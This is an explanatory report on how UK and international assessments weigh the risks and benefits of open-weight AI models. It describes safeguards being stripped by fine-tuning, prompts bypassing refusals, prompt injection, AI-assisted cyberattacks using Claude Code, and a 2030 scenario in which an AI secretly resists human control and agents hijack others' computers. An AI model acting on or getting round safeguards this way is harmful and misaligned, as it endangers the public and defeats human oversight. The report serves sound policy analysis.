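# Open-weight AI risks in UK and international government assessments

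## Open-weight models and the documents that assess them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are examples. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, keeps the parameters and lets other people use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Since 2023, several bodies have each examined what could go wrong when developers release capable open-weight models: the UK government, a House of Lords committee, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and an international group of scientists. They largely agree on how harm could arise, but much less on which danger should worry a government most.

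The open models have meanwhile been catching up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

### What publishing the weights changes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its day, has hundreds of billions of these parameters. The UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper of October 2023 states that they "do not map cleanly to human-interpretable concepts". Nobody can therefore remove a dangerous capability by reading through the file and deleting the part responsible.

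Most of the cost of building a model goes into finding its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that even Meta's older Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at cloud prices then. Someone who downloads the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the hardware to run the model.

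People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that restrict use. The UK government's papers use the terms "open source" or "open release". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), chose "open access" because the meaning of "open source" is disputed. The weights are what matter for misuse, whatever else is released with them.

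No one can recall a model's weights once they are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use and share it. Flaws are also harder to fix, because the developer can publish a better version but users may keep using the old one, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once.

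Kapoor and colleagues point out that by default the developer also does not see what people do with the model, whether they run it on their own machines, on rented cloud computers or through a service that hosts models. Hosting services know which models they are running, so some oversight is possible there, but there is none on a private machine.

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block harmful output. Some are filters, separate pieces of software that a person running the model at home can leave out. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can reverse that. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), judged that a few dozen training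 examples and some minutes of work undo the current fine-tuning methods for doing this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that well-meaning users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for an innocent purpose.

Closed models also carry risks. Users get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and thieves might steal their weights. Their outputs can also be used to pass on their abilities to other models. Researchers used responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train an open model, Alpaca, which lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. The UK government added that using a programming interface may take less skill than running a downloaded model, so an unskilled wrongdoer might do better with a closed model. Open and closed models therefore differ in degree on safeguards and monitoring, but they differ fundamentally on recall,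 because a developer can shut off access to a closed model but not to published weights.

### What openness is good for

The benefits of open-weight models come from the same properties as the dangers. When a developer retires a closed model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used it. A downloaded copy stays available, which worries security officials but lets scientists repeat earlier work. Some research also requires a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed. Auditors and journalists can examine open weights without the developer's permission, and having more people examine them makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw.

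Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can adapt an open-weight one to a minority language or to drafting medical notes. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers and keep its records on site. Witnesses told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that open models tend to be cheaper and more accessible, and that a market with only closed models would rely too heavily on a few suppliers. If thousands of products use the same model, they share its faults, much as a large part of the world's computers shared the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in their processors. Open weights also let people other than the developer decide what a model may say, which only the developer can do with a closed model.

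These benefits have limits. Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data cannot trace where its biases came from, and open models do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. The economic evidence is also thin. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute, so they argued by analogy with open-source software, which, according to one econometric study, should add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. The analogy may well hold, but it is hardly firmer than some of the evidence for the risks.

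### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and the other with some alternative, and comparing the results. The measured uplift depends heavily on which alternative the second group gets.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 volunteers take a written test on a hazardous subject without any help, and 10 pass. Another 100 take it with an open-weight model, and 60 pass. A third 100 take it with ordinary web search, which anyone with a browser can already use, and 55 pass. The model's uplift is 50 percentage points compared with no help but only 5 compared with web search, although its capability is the same in both comparisons.

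Marginal risk applies the same comparison to society at large. It is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from closed models, web search and other existing tools. It depends on more than a model's test score, because knowing how to do something is often not the hard part, and defences may stop an attempt that starts well. Kapoor and colleagues propose that an assessor judge the marginal risk of a given misuse by describing the threat, establishing the risk and defences that exist without open models, and only then looking for evidence that open models add risk. The assessor should also consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state any assumptions.

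Kapoor and colleagues held seven published studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete. Taken alone, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. The team then assessed two cases itself. It judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers have had such tools for years and defenders can use the new ones too. It judged the risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because fine-tuned open models let people with no particular skill produce images of a specific person, with no developer to stop them. The team made both judgements in February 2024 and expected such judgements to change as models and defences improved.

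In January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right test for openness. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) raises a problem with this test, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If five more open models followed in the invented trial, each helping 4 more volunteers in a hundred to pass than the model before it, the pass rate would rise from 60% to 80%, against 55% for web search, yet no single release would have added more than 5 percentage points. An assessor who approved each release would have approved the total increase without ever assessing it. A low marginal risk also doesn't settle whether to release a model, since the framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover misuses that nobody has thought of.

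### Four harms and four ways of weighing them

The assessments repeatedly discuss four kinds of harm. A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease or death. A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive, and the concern is that AI makes it cheaper to produce, more plentiful and perhaps more persuasive. Sexual abuse imagery here mainly means child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including images that people make or alter with AI, though writers often also discuss sexual images of non-consenting adults.

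Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and a harm can be high on one and low on the other. A certain loss of 100 lives and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 both have an expected toll of 100 deaths. A police force would probably prioritise the certain loss, while an emergency planner might well prioritise the unlikely disaster.

Harms also differ in the strength of the evidence for them. Investigators may know of one harm from victims and seized files, and of another only from laboratory tests or expert opinion. A government that acts only on documented harm will almost automatically put abuse imagery ahead of biological weapons, regardless of how severe it thinks each is.

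Finally, reversibility refers to whether the harm can be undone. The release itself never can be, because no one can recall published weights, however they are used. A company can often restore a hacked system from backups and fix the vulnerability. A newspaper can correct a false story, though the correction may reach fewer people. A victim cannot get back an image that strangers have copied, and no one can undo deaths from a deliberate epidemic.

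### The probability yardstick

Several of the British documents express likelihood in fixed phrases from the probability yardstick, a scale UK intelligence analysts use to match each phrase to a range of percentages.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
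| Almost certain | 95–100% |

According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts prefer words to numbers because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would look too exact. But words can also mislead. In ordinary speech, "a realistic possibility" might mean something improbable, but on the yardstick it means nearly even odds. "Highly unlikely" can mean a chance as high as one in five, which few people would accept for a disaster.

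The period an assessment covers matters as much as the probability phrase it uses. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published by the UK government in October 2023, includes the probability yardstick and covers about eighteen months. The Lords committee looked three years ahead. If a danger has a constant 15% chance of occurring in any eighteen months, it has about a 42% chance of occurring within five years. The same danger would therefore be "highly unlikely" over eighteen months but a "realistic possibility" over five years.

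The yardstick also does not measure the quality of the evidence. Analysts express that with a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, so they can call an event highly likely and still admit that the evidence is weak. The UK government did not give confidence ratings for the judgements in Annex B.

### The documents in order of date

- October 2023: *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, which the UK government wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the publication page the UK government (2023) states that the paper "does not represent government policy".
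- October 2023: *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the Government Office for Science, for policymakers. It carries a similar disclaimer.
- October 2023: Annex B, with no named author and with intelligence assessments among its sources. It has no disclaimer of its own, but the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists it as one of three parts of the discussion paper.
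- 2 February 2024: *Large language models and generative AI*, by the Lords committee, after hearing 41 witnesses. It consists of Parliament's advice to the government and is not government policy.
- 2 May 2024: the government's response to the committee, listed on the UK Parliament's *Large language models* page. This one does state the government's position.
- May 2024 and January 2025: the interim and first full editions of the International AI Safety Report, by independent scientists under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for policymakers worldwide. They are not the policy of any government. A *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November 2025.
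- December 2025: the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of government-led testing and not a statement of policy. The institute's shorter posts on open-weight models appeared in 2025 and July 2026.
- 3 February 2026: *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

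## The UK government's frontier AI papers of October 2023

On 26 October 2023, six days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, the UK government released three papers on the dangers of advanced AI. Ministers presented them as parts of a single report, but they weigh the dangers differently. The main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, does not rank them. Annex A, which looks ahead to 2030, treats future risks largely as bigger versions of present ones. Annex B, which looks only to 2025, puts digital crime first on its list and weapons last.

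Some of this follows from what each paper covers.

| Paper | Systems covered | Period | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | General-purpose models at the frontier | The present and the next few years | Published research, with comments from eight outside reviewers |
| Annex A | General-purpose models at the frontier | To 2030 | More than 50 experts and published research |
| Annex B | AI that generates text, images, audio or video, except in military use | To 2025 | Research, expert views and intelligence assessments |

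The choice of which systems to cover mattered most for child sexual abuse material, which offenders make with image generators. The discussion paper excludes narrow systems, giving the image generator DALL·E 3 as an example, and has no section on this material. A diagram of the summit's scope does include specialised models with dangerous capabilities, with bioengineering as the example, but it excludes general models behind the frontier, which then included most open-weight models. Annex B has a wider definition, which covers abuse images and cloned voices.

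### Open release in the discussion paper

Before describing specific harms, the discussion paper lists six conditions that could make many of them worse. Models are hard to make safe, hard to test and hard to track once in use. Safety standards do not yet exist, developers have too little incentive to spend on safety, and a few companies may come to dominate the market. The paper discusses open release under tracking. Officials wanted someone to be able to spot misuse, notice malfunctions and work out who is liable for harm, all of which is difficult when copies of a model run on private machines. The difficulty is the same whether a user is writing phishing emails or asking about toxins, so the government's argument about openness was general rather than specific to biology.

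The UK government judged open release weaker than access through a programming interface on monitoring, recall and safeguards. Officials doubted that licences forbidding harmful use would be effective, because people often disregard them. They knew of one research proposal for making harmful fine-tuning more expensive and thought it too early to judge. In the same passage, however, they called open release essential for innovation and for wider research into AI safety.

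Officials gave only one sentence to the point that hosted access may take less skill and so may also lower the bar for misuse. It deserves more, because the government's main claim about misuse was that frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to make things easier for less sophisticated wrongdoers. A fraudster who cannot install a model can still use a website, although the company running it may notice the fraud and close the account. Nobody can do that to a competent user with a private copy. Which kind of access is more dangerous depends on the wrongdoer's skill and persistence, and the paper has no evidence on how many wrongdoers could run a model themselves. The difference between the two kinds of access also shrinks when a hosting service offers an open-weight model through its own interface.

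A developer could also lose control of a closed model through theft. The UK government thought developers would need to invest much more in security to keep out the best-resourced attackers.

The paper's list of six conditions includes both open release and market concentration. Officials worried that high training costs shut out smaller firms and that an early lead might grow, since the leader collects users' data and can use its own AI to speed up its research. Smaller firms rely on open weights to work with capable models, so a government that restricted open release to make models easier to track could make concentration worse. The paper lists both problems without weighing one against the other, and mentions the related worry about regulatory capture, which the Lords later took up, only in a footnote.

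### Three kinds of misuse compared

The discussion paper covers specific misuses of AI, beginning with "dual-use science" (research that can serve good or harmful ends, here mainly in biology and chemistry), followed by cyberattack and disinformation. The UK government was more hesitant about the first than about the other two, and noted that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. Models could already tailor scientific information to a user and help to plan or troubleshoot laboratory experiments, but officials judged the effect on biological and chemical security to be limited so far, and significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained.

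The papers also acknowledged that studies had not controlled for web search, so it was unclear whether the models added anything to what a search engine already offered. Kapoor and colleagues set out this question of marginal risk in full four months later. The concern about biology therefore rested mainly on a forecast that future models would know more, reason better and plan more complex work, while laboratories became more automated.

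The science section discusses openness only in connection with biological design tools, specialised models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. Developers often publish these tools openly, and the UK government observed that this makes safeguards hard to apply. General-purpose models can operate the tools, which makes them usable by people with less expertise. The danger officials described was therefore that a general model, perhaps a closed one, could help someone use a specialised model that is already public. Keeping the weights of general models private would not restrict access to those specialised tools.

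The cyber section is much firmer. The UK government judged frontier AI "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks" and cited examples that had already occurred. AI had helped to write viruses that keep changing to avoid detection, which used to take an expert considerable time. Criminals were using it to impersonate trusted voices and write convincing messages to steal passwords. This was serious because most attackers get into an organisation by deceiving its staff. Even so, officials said the models available at the time provided limited uplift, since they often made things up or gave unhelpful answers.

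The paper worded some claims more strongly than its evidence supported. Users of hacking forums had claimed to be recreating malware with ChatGPT, but people on such forums tend to exaggerate. The paper also says that AI creates new attack techniques, but its example, malware that stays harmless until it recognises its intended victim, comes from a 2018 security conference presentation, four years before ChatGPT. Officials were also unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. Defenders can use the same models to scan for weaknesses and spot unusual activity, but they might fall behind for a while, because finding and repairing vulnerabilities with AI may take more capable models than existed in 2023.

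The UK government saw some evidence that cheap, realistic AI content was already helping disinformation campaigns. It expected more people to run such campaigns as costs fell, and it expected messages to become more persuasive once AI could tailor them to each reader. But it also acknowledged that disinformation written by people was already cheap, which limits how much a propagandist can save. The section cites OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an earlier model, in which readers could tell the larger models' text from human writing only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This result does not show whether readers believed the text or changed their minds because of it.

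Neither the cyber section nor the disinformation section mentions open release. The weak safeguards described in the cyber section are refusals that users can bypass with clever prompts. This is mostly a problem for closed models, since someone with the weights can train the refusals away. So the paper's best-documented misuse was already happening with hosted models such as ChatGPT.

### Annex A on open and closed markets

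Annex A comes from the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Its account of open release is more even-handed than the discussion paper's because it covers both what open models might do and what a world without them would be like.

The UK government said that open models pose "a qualitatively different challenge". They give malicious people more opportunity, and they greatly increase the number of people a regulator would have to reach. A regulator can deal with one company when a model is closed, but may have to deal with anyone who downloads and changes an open one. The government set these risks against the benefits of outside scrutiny and adaptation.

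A market with only a few closed models would offer fewer opportunities for misuse, but its failures would spread further. Annex A gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of a model by hiding instructions in text it will read. Such an attack, or an undetected bias, could affect every product built on the same model. The office also worried about unequal access and about large companies buying up start-ups. It added that these risks might grow if the makers of a few closed models gained disproportionate influence over the rules for those models, but it cited no instance of this. The Lords looked for instances a few months later.

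The annex also gave a reason to treat companies' statements with care. AI developers need to seem powerful to attract investment, and the office thought it highly likely that this affected what industry figures said in public and in private. Company staff were also among the office's advisers. The acknowledgements name seven people from Google DeepMind, at least one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one from Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its image models. They name nobody from Meta, then the largest company releasing open-weight language models. The list includes far more academics than company staff, and nothing in the text appears to favour anyone, but closed-model companies were better represented than open-weight ones.

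Most of the experts the office consulted did not expect open models to catch up with those of the leading laboratories, which had more money, data and computing power. The office noted that this forecast could prove wrong, because Meta had the resources to compete and was still releasing its models, and because someone might find a way to get similar performance from much less computing power.

### The scenarios for 2030

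Annex A also contains five short scenarios describing how AI might develop by 2030 without new intervention by the UK government. Open access is central to two of them.

In the "Unpredictable advanced AI" scenario, a chip shortage slows the large companies during the 2020s. Some well-known developers, uneasy that so few firms hold so much power, leave them and join the open-source community. Open-source developers have less computing power, so they link existing systems and tools together, and in the late 2020s this produces agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves. The developers release these agents with few safety measures. Some users cause accidents, because an agent may hijack other people's data and computers to reach its goal, and other users do harm on purpose. Cyberattacks on infrastructure and public services become far more frequent and severe. In 2030 the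 intelligence services begin to learn of terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with these tools. Academics also use the tools to make a series of rapid discoveries.

The main problem in "AI 'Wild West'" is the number of AI models, which are only moderately capable. Large companies, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states all supply AI systems. Criminals clone voices and faces to commit fraud, and foreign governments do so for espionage and political interference. Thieves take trade secrets on a large scale. Mainstream companies' safeguards work fairly well, but the authorities cannot keep up with the number and variety of other systems. So many people fall victim to organised crime that unrest follows, although nothing in the scenario approaches a catastrophe.

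Biological weapons appear in only one of the five scenarios, and only as attempts. In the two open-access scenarios, the harms the public suffers are cyberattacks, fraud and deception.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a longer version of the scenarios, scores each one from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on several scales.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
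| Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife's edge | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Both scenarios with wide access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with tight access score 4 or 5. This pattern comes from how the Government Office for Science chose the scenarios, so it illustrates a trade-off between openness and safety but is not evidence that the trade-off exists. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the office's update of the exercise, explains the method. The office took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible ones, and experts then voted on the remaining 13 and picked the five they judged most diverse and informative. No future combining open models with good safety, or closed models with poor safety, made the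 final five. The office had also deliberately excluded benign scenarios because it wanted to test policies under strain.

The 2026 edition fits only half of this pattern. In its most extreme scenario, "Take-Off", the leading systems are closed and under American control, and one of them has secretly acquired the goal of resisting human control. The Government Office for Science gave this scenario 2 out of 5 for distribution and 1 for security. The scenario with the widest access, "Open Frontier", still scores only 2 for security. Open-weight models come much closer to closed ones in this scenario, which makes other countries less dependent on the United States and spreads the economic benefits. However, attackers generally gain more from AI than defenders do.

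In Annex A, the UK government argued that work on today's risks is likely to be good preparation for some future ones, because future risks would include more acute versions of today's. It judged that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". This reasoning is sound for fraud or cyberattack. A bank that learns to detect today's cloned voices, for example, is better prepared for tomorrow's. The reasoning is weaker for biological weapons, because learning to detect cloned voices does not help a health service contain an epidemic. The phrase "some future Frontier risks" allows for such exceptions. The government also objected only to pursuing future risks at the expense of present ones, which does not rule out preparing for both.

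### Annex B's ranking

Only Annex B ranks the risks explicitly. The UK government judged that digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, were the most likely and would have the highest impact to 2025. It expected risks to politics and society, such as voter manipulation, to become more likely and eventually as significant as digital risks. Physical risks would probably rise as companies built AI into infrastructure and other physical systems.

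Annex B ranks scams above weapons for impact as well as likelihood, although a biological attack could kill far more people than any scam. The ranking makes sense if "impact" means the harm people would actually suffer by 2025, because fraud happens every day and a rare disaster will probably not occur in so short a period. But Annex B does not specify whether it means this or how severe each event would be if it happened. Bengio and colleagues' distinction between probability and severity would have helped here.

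The ranking also applies to the digital category as a whole and does not rank abuse images against cyberattacks. Annex B then describes the most significant risks in six entries, none devoted to abuse images. It mentions them again only among the crimes that AI would make more frequent and sophisticated, together with ransomware and voice cloning. Annex B is the only one of the three papers that puts abuse imagery in the top category, but it covers the subject in only a few words and gives no numbers.

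Much of the analysis is organised by type of offender. The UK government judged it highly likely that criminals would adopt generative AI at the same pace as everyone else, though they would be less likely to succeed in using it to create new kinds of malware. AI could help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment, funding, weapons development and planning. But a sophisticated physical attack also requires materials and equipment, and analysts were "almost certain" (the yardstick's strongest term, meaning a probability of at least 95%) that this would remain an obstacle to 2025.

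The last of the six entries is "weapon instruction". Generative AI can bring together knowledge about physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. The leading companies were building safeguards against providing this information, but the safeguards varied in quality. Other barriers were almost certain to persist until 2025, including the need for components, equipment and the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. The UK government added that these barriers had been falling and that generative AI could speed up the fall. Because the assessment stopped at 2025, it could not cover how far they might fall later, and someone planning for 2035 might reasonably draw a very different conclusion from the same entry.

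Annex B devotes a paragraph to open models. It states that they were spreading AI technology quickly by reducing the barriers to building AI systems, and that the UK government considered this a matter of global security, especially where a model lacked effective safeguards. The argument is general, as in the discussion paper. Annex B does not connect open models with weapons or abuse images in particular.

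### Two forecasts and how they turned out

Two of Annex B's judgements are definite enough to check. The UK government thought it highly unlikely (10–20% on the yardstick) that open models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025, and unlikely (25–35%) that generative AI would "fully automate computer hacking" by then. "By 2025" could mean the start or end of the year, and elsewhere the annex refers to the next eighteen months, which ran to April 2025. The end of 2025 is the hardest test for both forecasts.

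The one about open models held. It looked less secure in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that it had trained, according to the Government Office for Science, at a fraction of the cost of Western competitors. China has led in open-weight models since. But in June 2026 the office still considered it uncertain whether the gap between open and closed models would become much narrower by 2030, and the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate put the best open models behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Neither is a measurement from December 2025, but an open model that had taken the overall lead by then would have had to lose it within months, and there is no sign of that.

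Annex A reached the right conclusion, but its reasoning looks weaker now. It predicted that the cost of computing would hold back open developers, with Meta as the main exception. A Chinese company with cheaper training then closed much of the gap, which is close to the possibility the office had said could upset its expectations.

The forecast is also a weaker guide to danger than it may appear, because what someone can do with an open model depends on how capable that model is, not on whether a better one exists. If closed models improve quickly, open ones can stay behind them and still pass the level that worried officials in 2023. Closed models have improved quickly. The Government Office for Science cites the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of software tasks, in the time they would take a person, at which AI models fail half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes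 in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. An open model several months behind would still be far ahead of any model that existed when the government wrote its papers.

The hacking forecast came closer to being wrong. Annex B does not define full automation, but a strict reading would be an AI system that carries out an entire attack without human direction. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The AI sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic called a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. People still chose the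 targets and approved the main steps, so the forecast held for 2025, but it would be unwise to rely on it for later years. Claude is a closed model, so the incident also shows that a skilled group could misuse hosted access on a large scale without access to published weights.

Two correct forecasts are weak evidence of good judgement. If the true chances were 15% and 30%, the midpoints of the two ranges, and the events were independent, the probability of both forecasts holding would be 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%. At least one would therefore fail about 40% of the time even if the analysts had perfect judgement, and they could easily have got both right with rather poor judgement.

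### From the papers to Bletchley

When ministers presented the papers, they ordered the risks differently from Annex B. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, listed chemical and biological weapons first, then terrorism, and then criminals who might use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud "or even child sexual abuse". He ended with loss of control over AI, which he called the most unlikely and extreme case and nothing to lose sleep over. Because this was a speech rather than an assessment, he may simply have started with the gravest misuse. But the summit had similar priorities. The UK government announced that the summit would focus on loss of control and on the use of cyberattacks and biological weapons by non-state groups. Crime and online safety came under a separate discussion of AI's wider effects on society.

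On the day of the speech, the Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, noted that critics had accused the summit of a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". The Government Office for Science had warned against something similar in Annex A, which the government published the same day. The criticism was only partly fair, since cyberattack was already a real risk in 2023 and was one of the summit's main subjects. It was fairer about abuse imagery, which was already causing harm but had only a small place on the agenda.

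Sunak also said that the UK would not rush to regulate. It would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and he wanted governments and companies to make sure that systems were safe before release. Such tests matter most for open models because nobody can withdraw them after release, as participants at Bletchley recognised. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which contains the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables, records "particular concern" at one of them about the misuse of open models for that reason. Participants in that roundtable also said that open models provide transparency and enable research, and they asked for an open discussion of how to balance these benefits against the risks.

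According to the roundtable on misuse, current systems such as GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks. The UK Government's summary covers cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons in the same sentence, without indicating that either threat was nearer. Scientists at another roundtable, led by the chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and thought that the size of a model mattered. The roundtable for national policymakers had open-source models on its agenda, but its chair's summary does not mention them. None of the eight roundtable summaries proposes restricting open release.

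## How the House of Lords inquiry ranked the risks of language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on 2 February 2024, three months after Bletchley. It thought the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to near-term risks and commercial opportunities. Like Annex B, its report puts ordinary crime ahead of catastrophe. But the committee estimated how severe each kind of harm might be, which the government had not done in Annex B.

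The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament. The call for evidence, which appears in SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models*, asked about the greatest risks of the next three years and what would follow if open-source models proliferated. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, read over 900 pages of written evidence, met small businesses and visited Google. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised the members. The committee ran no tests, so its conclusions are based on testimony and published work, including the government's October papers.

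### A scale of deaths and pounds

In Chapter 5 of its report, on risk, the committee found little consistency in how other writers defined or measured the dangers of AI, and warned that some organisations may have an interest in exaggerating or downplaying risks. For a common measure, it used the severity scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies the country should prepare for.

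| Level | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions of pounds | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions of pounds | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions of pounds | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions of pounds | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |

The committee called its use of the scale approximate, and it took only part of the register's method. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains the rest. Officials score each risk on seven dimensions of impact, including human welfare, essential services, the environment and international relations, and then combine the scores. Public outrage and strain on the police and the courts count towards separate dimensions. The Cabinet Office gives deaths, casualties and cost only as examples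 of indicators.

The register also pairs every impact with a likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Societal* (2023), the register's page on social risks, shows five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. The committee left out these bands and described likelihood in words. It gave no probability for any single near-term risk and judged catastrophic risks "not likely within three years".

The phrase "not likely" is not on the probability yardstick, where "unlikely" means 25–35%, and in ordinary English it could mean any probability below 50%. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*, the 2023 register gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years, the highest of any catastrophic risk. A pandemic was therefore also "not likely", but the government still had to prepare for one. A reader cannot tell whether the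 committee thought an AI catastrophe was about as likely as a pandemic or a hundred times less likely.

### Near-term risks

The committee expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper to commit over the three years, without creating new kinds of danger. It named four areas of concern but said the list was not exhaustive. It rated the likely impacts between minor and moderate, which on the scale means at most 200 deaths or some hundreds of millions of pounds. For each area it sketched a reasonable worst case, which in the register means the worst plausible version of an event after planners exclude highly unlikely variations.

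The committee began with cyberattack. It expected hostile states, organised criminals and unskilled hackers to be interested in language models, which make it easier to write deceptive emails, build fraudulent websites and clone a voice to get past a security check. It had little evidence that this was already happening. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, gave the most direct account in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). His firm had seen little or no direct evidence of AI in the incidents it handled, though it had heard anecdotes of fraud with fake emails and cloned voices. He rated the added risk small to moderate, and worth watching because ransomware had already made the background risk high. NCC sells protection against hackers, so it had no obvious reason to understate the threat. In the committee's reasonable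 worst case, attackers use language models to infect more of the systems behind critical public services or infrastructure.

On terrorism, the committee cited a Europol report that language models are useful for propaganda, and added that they could translate it automatically or give instructions for attacks. It was also concerned that people might fine-tune openly available models on archives of extremist material. Something similar happened in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the message board 4chan. Users there reportedly took less than two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech, and got around takedown notices. This is good evidence that safeguards and takedown orders fail once weights are public, but it involved hate speech rather than attacks. The reasonable worst case is a rise in attacks directly attributable to AI-written propaganda or to AI instructions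 for building weapons.

The committee included synthetic child sexual abuse material even though offenders make it with image generators rather than language models. The harm was already occurring. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, had reported that offenders could download legal software and produce illegal images offline "with no opportunity for detection". Ian Hogarth, who led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce (the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute), told the committee that offenders had fine-tuned open-source image generators to produce this material, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The committee expected more images to circulate, grooming and coercion to increase, and police to have more difficulty finding real children who need help.

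AI images were still a small part of the total, reportedly found on 255,000 web pages in a year. In the reasonable worst case, illegal material becomes so widely available that law enforcement cannot cope.

Disinformation worried the witnesses most. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, was "extremely worried" about it, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ranked it first among his concerns. Lyric Jain, whose company, Logically, sells services to counter disinformation, estimated that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent at least $10 million on its campaign around the 2016 American election, and that someone could now produce comparable material for $1,000. Logically had also tried disinformation prompts on popular models with safeguards, and 85% of the prompts got through.

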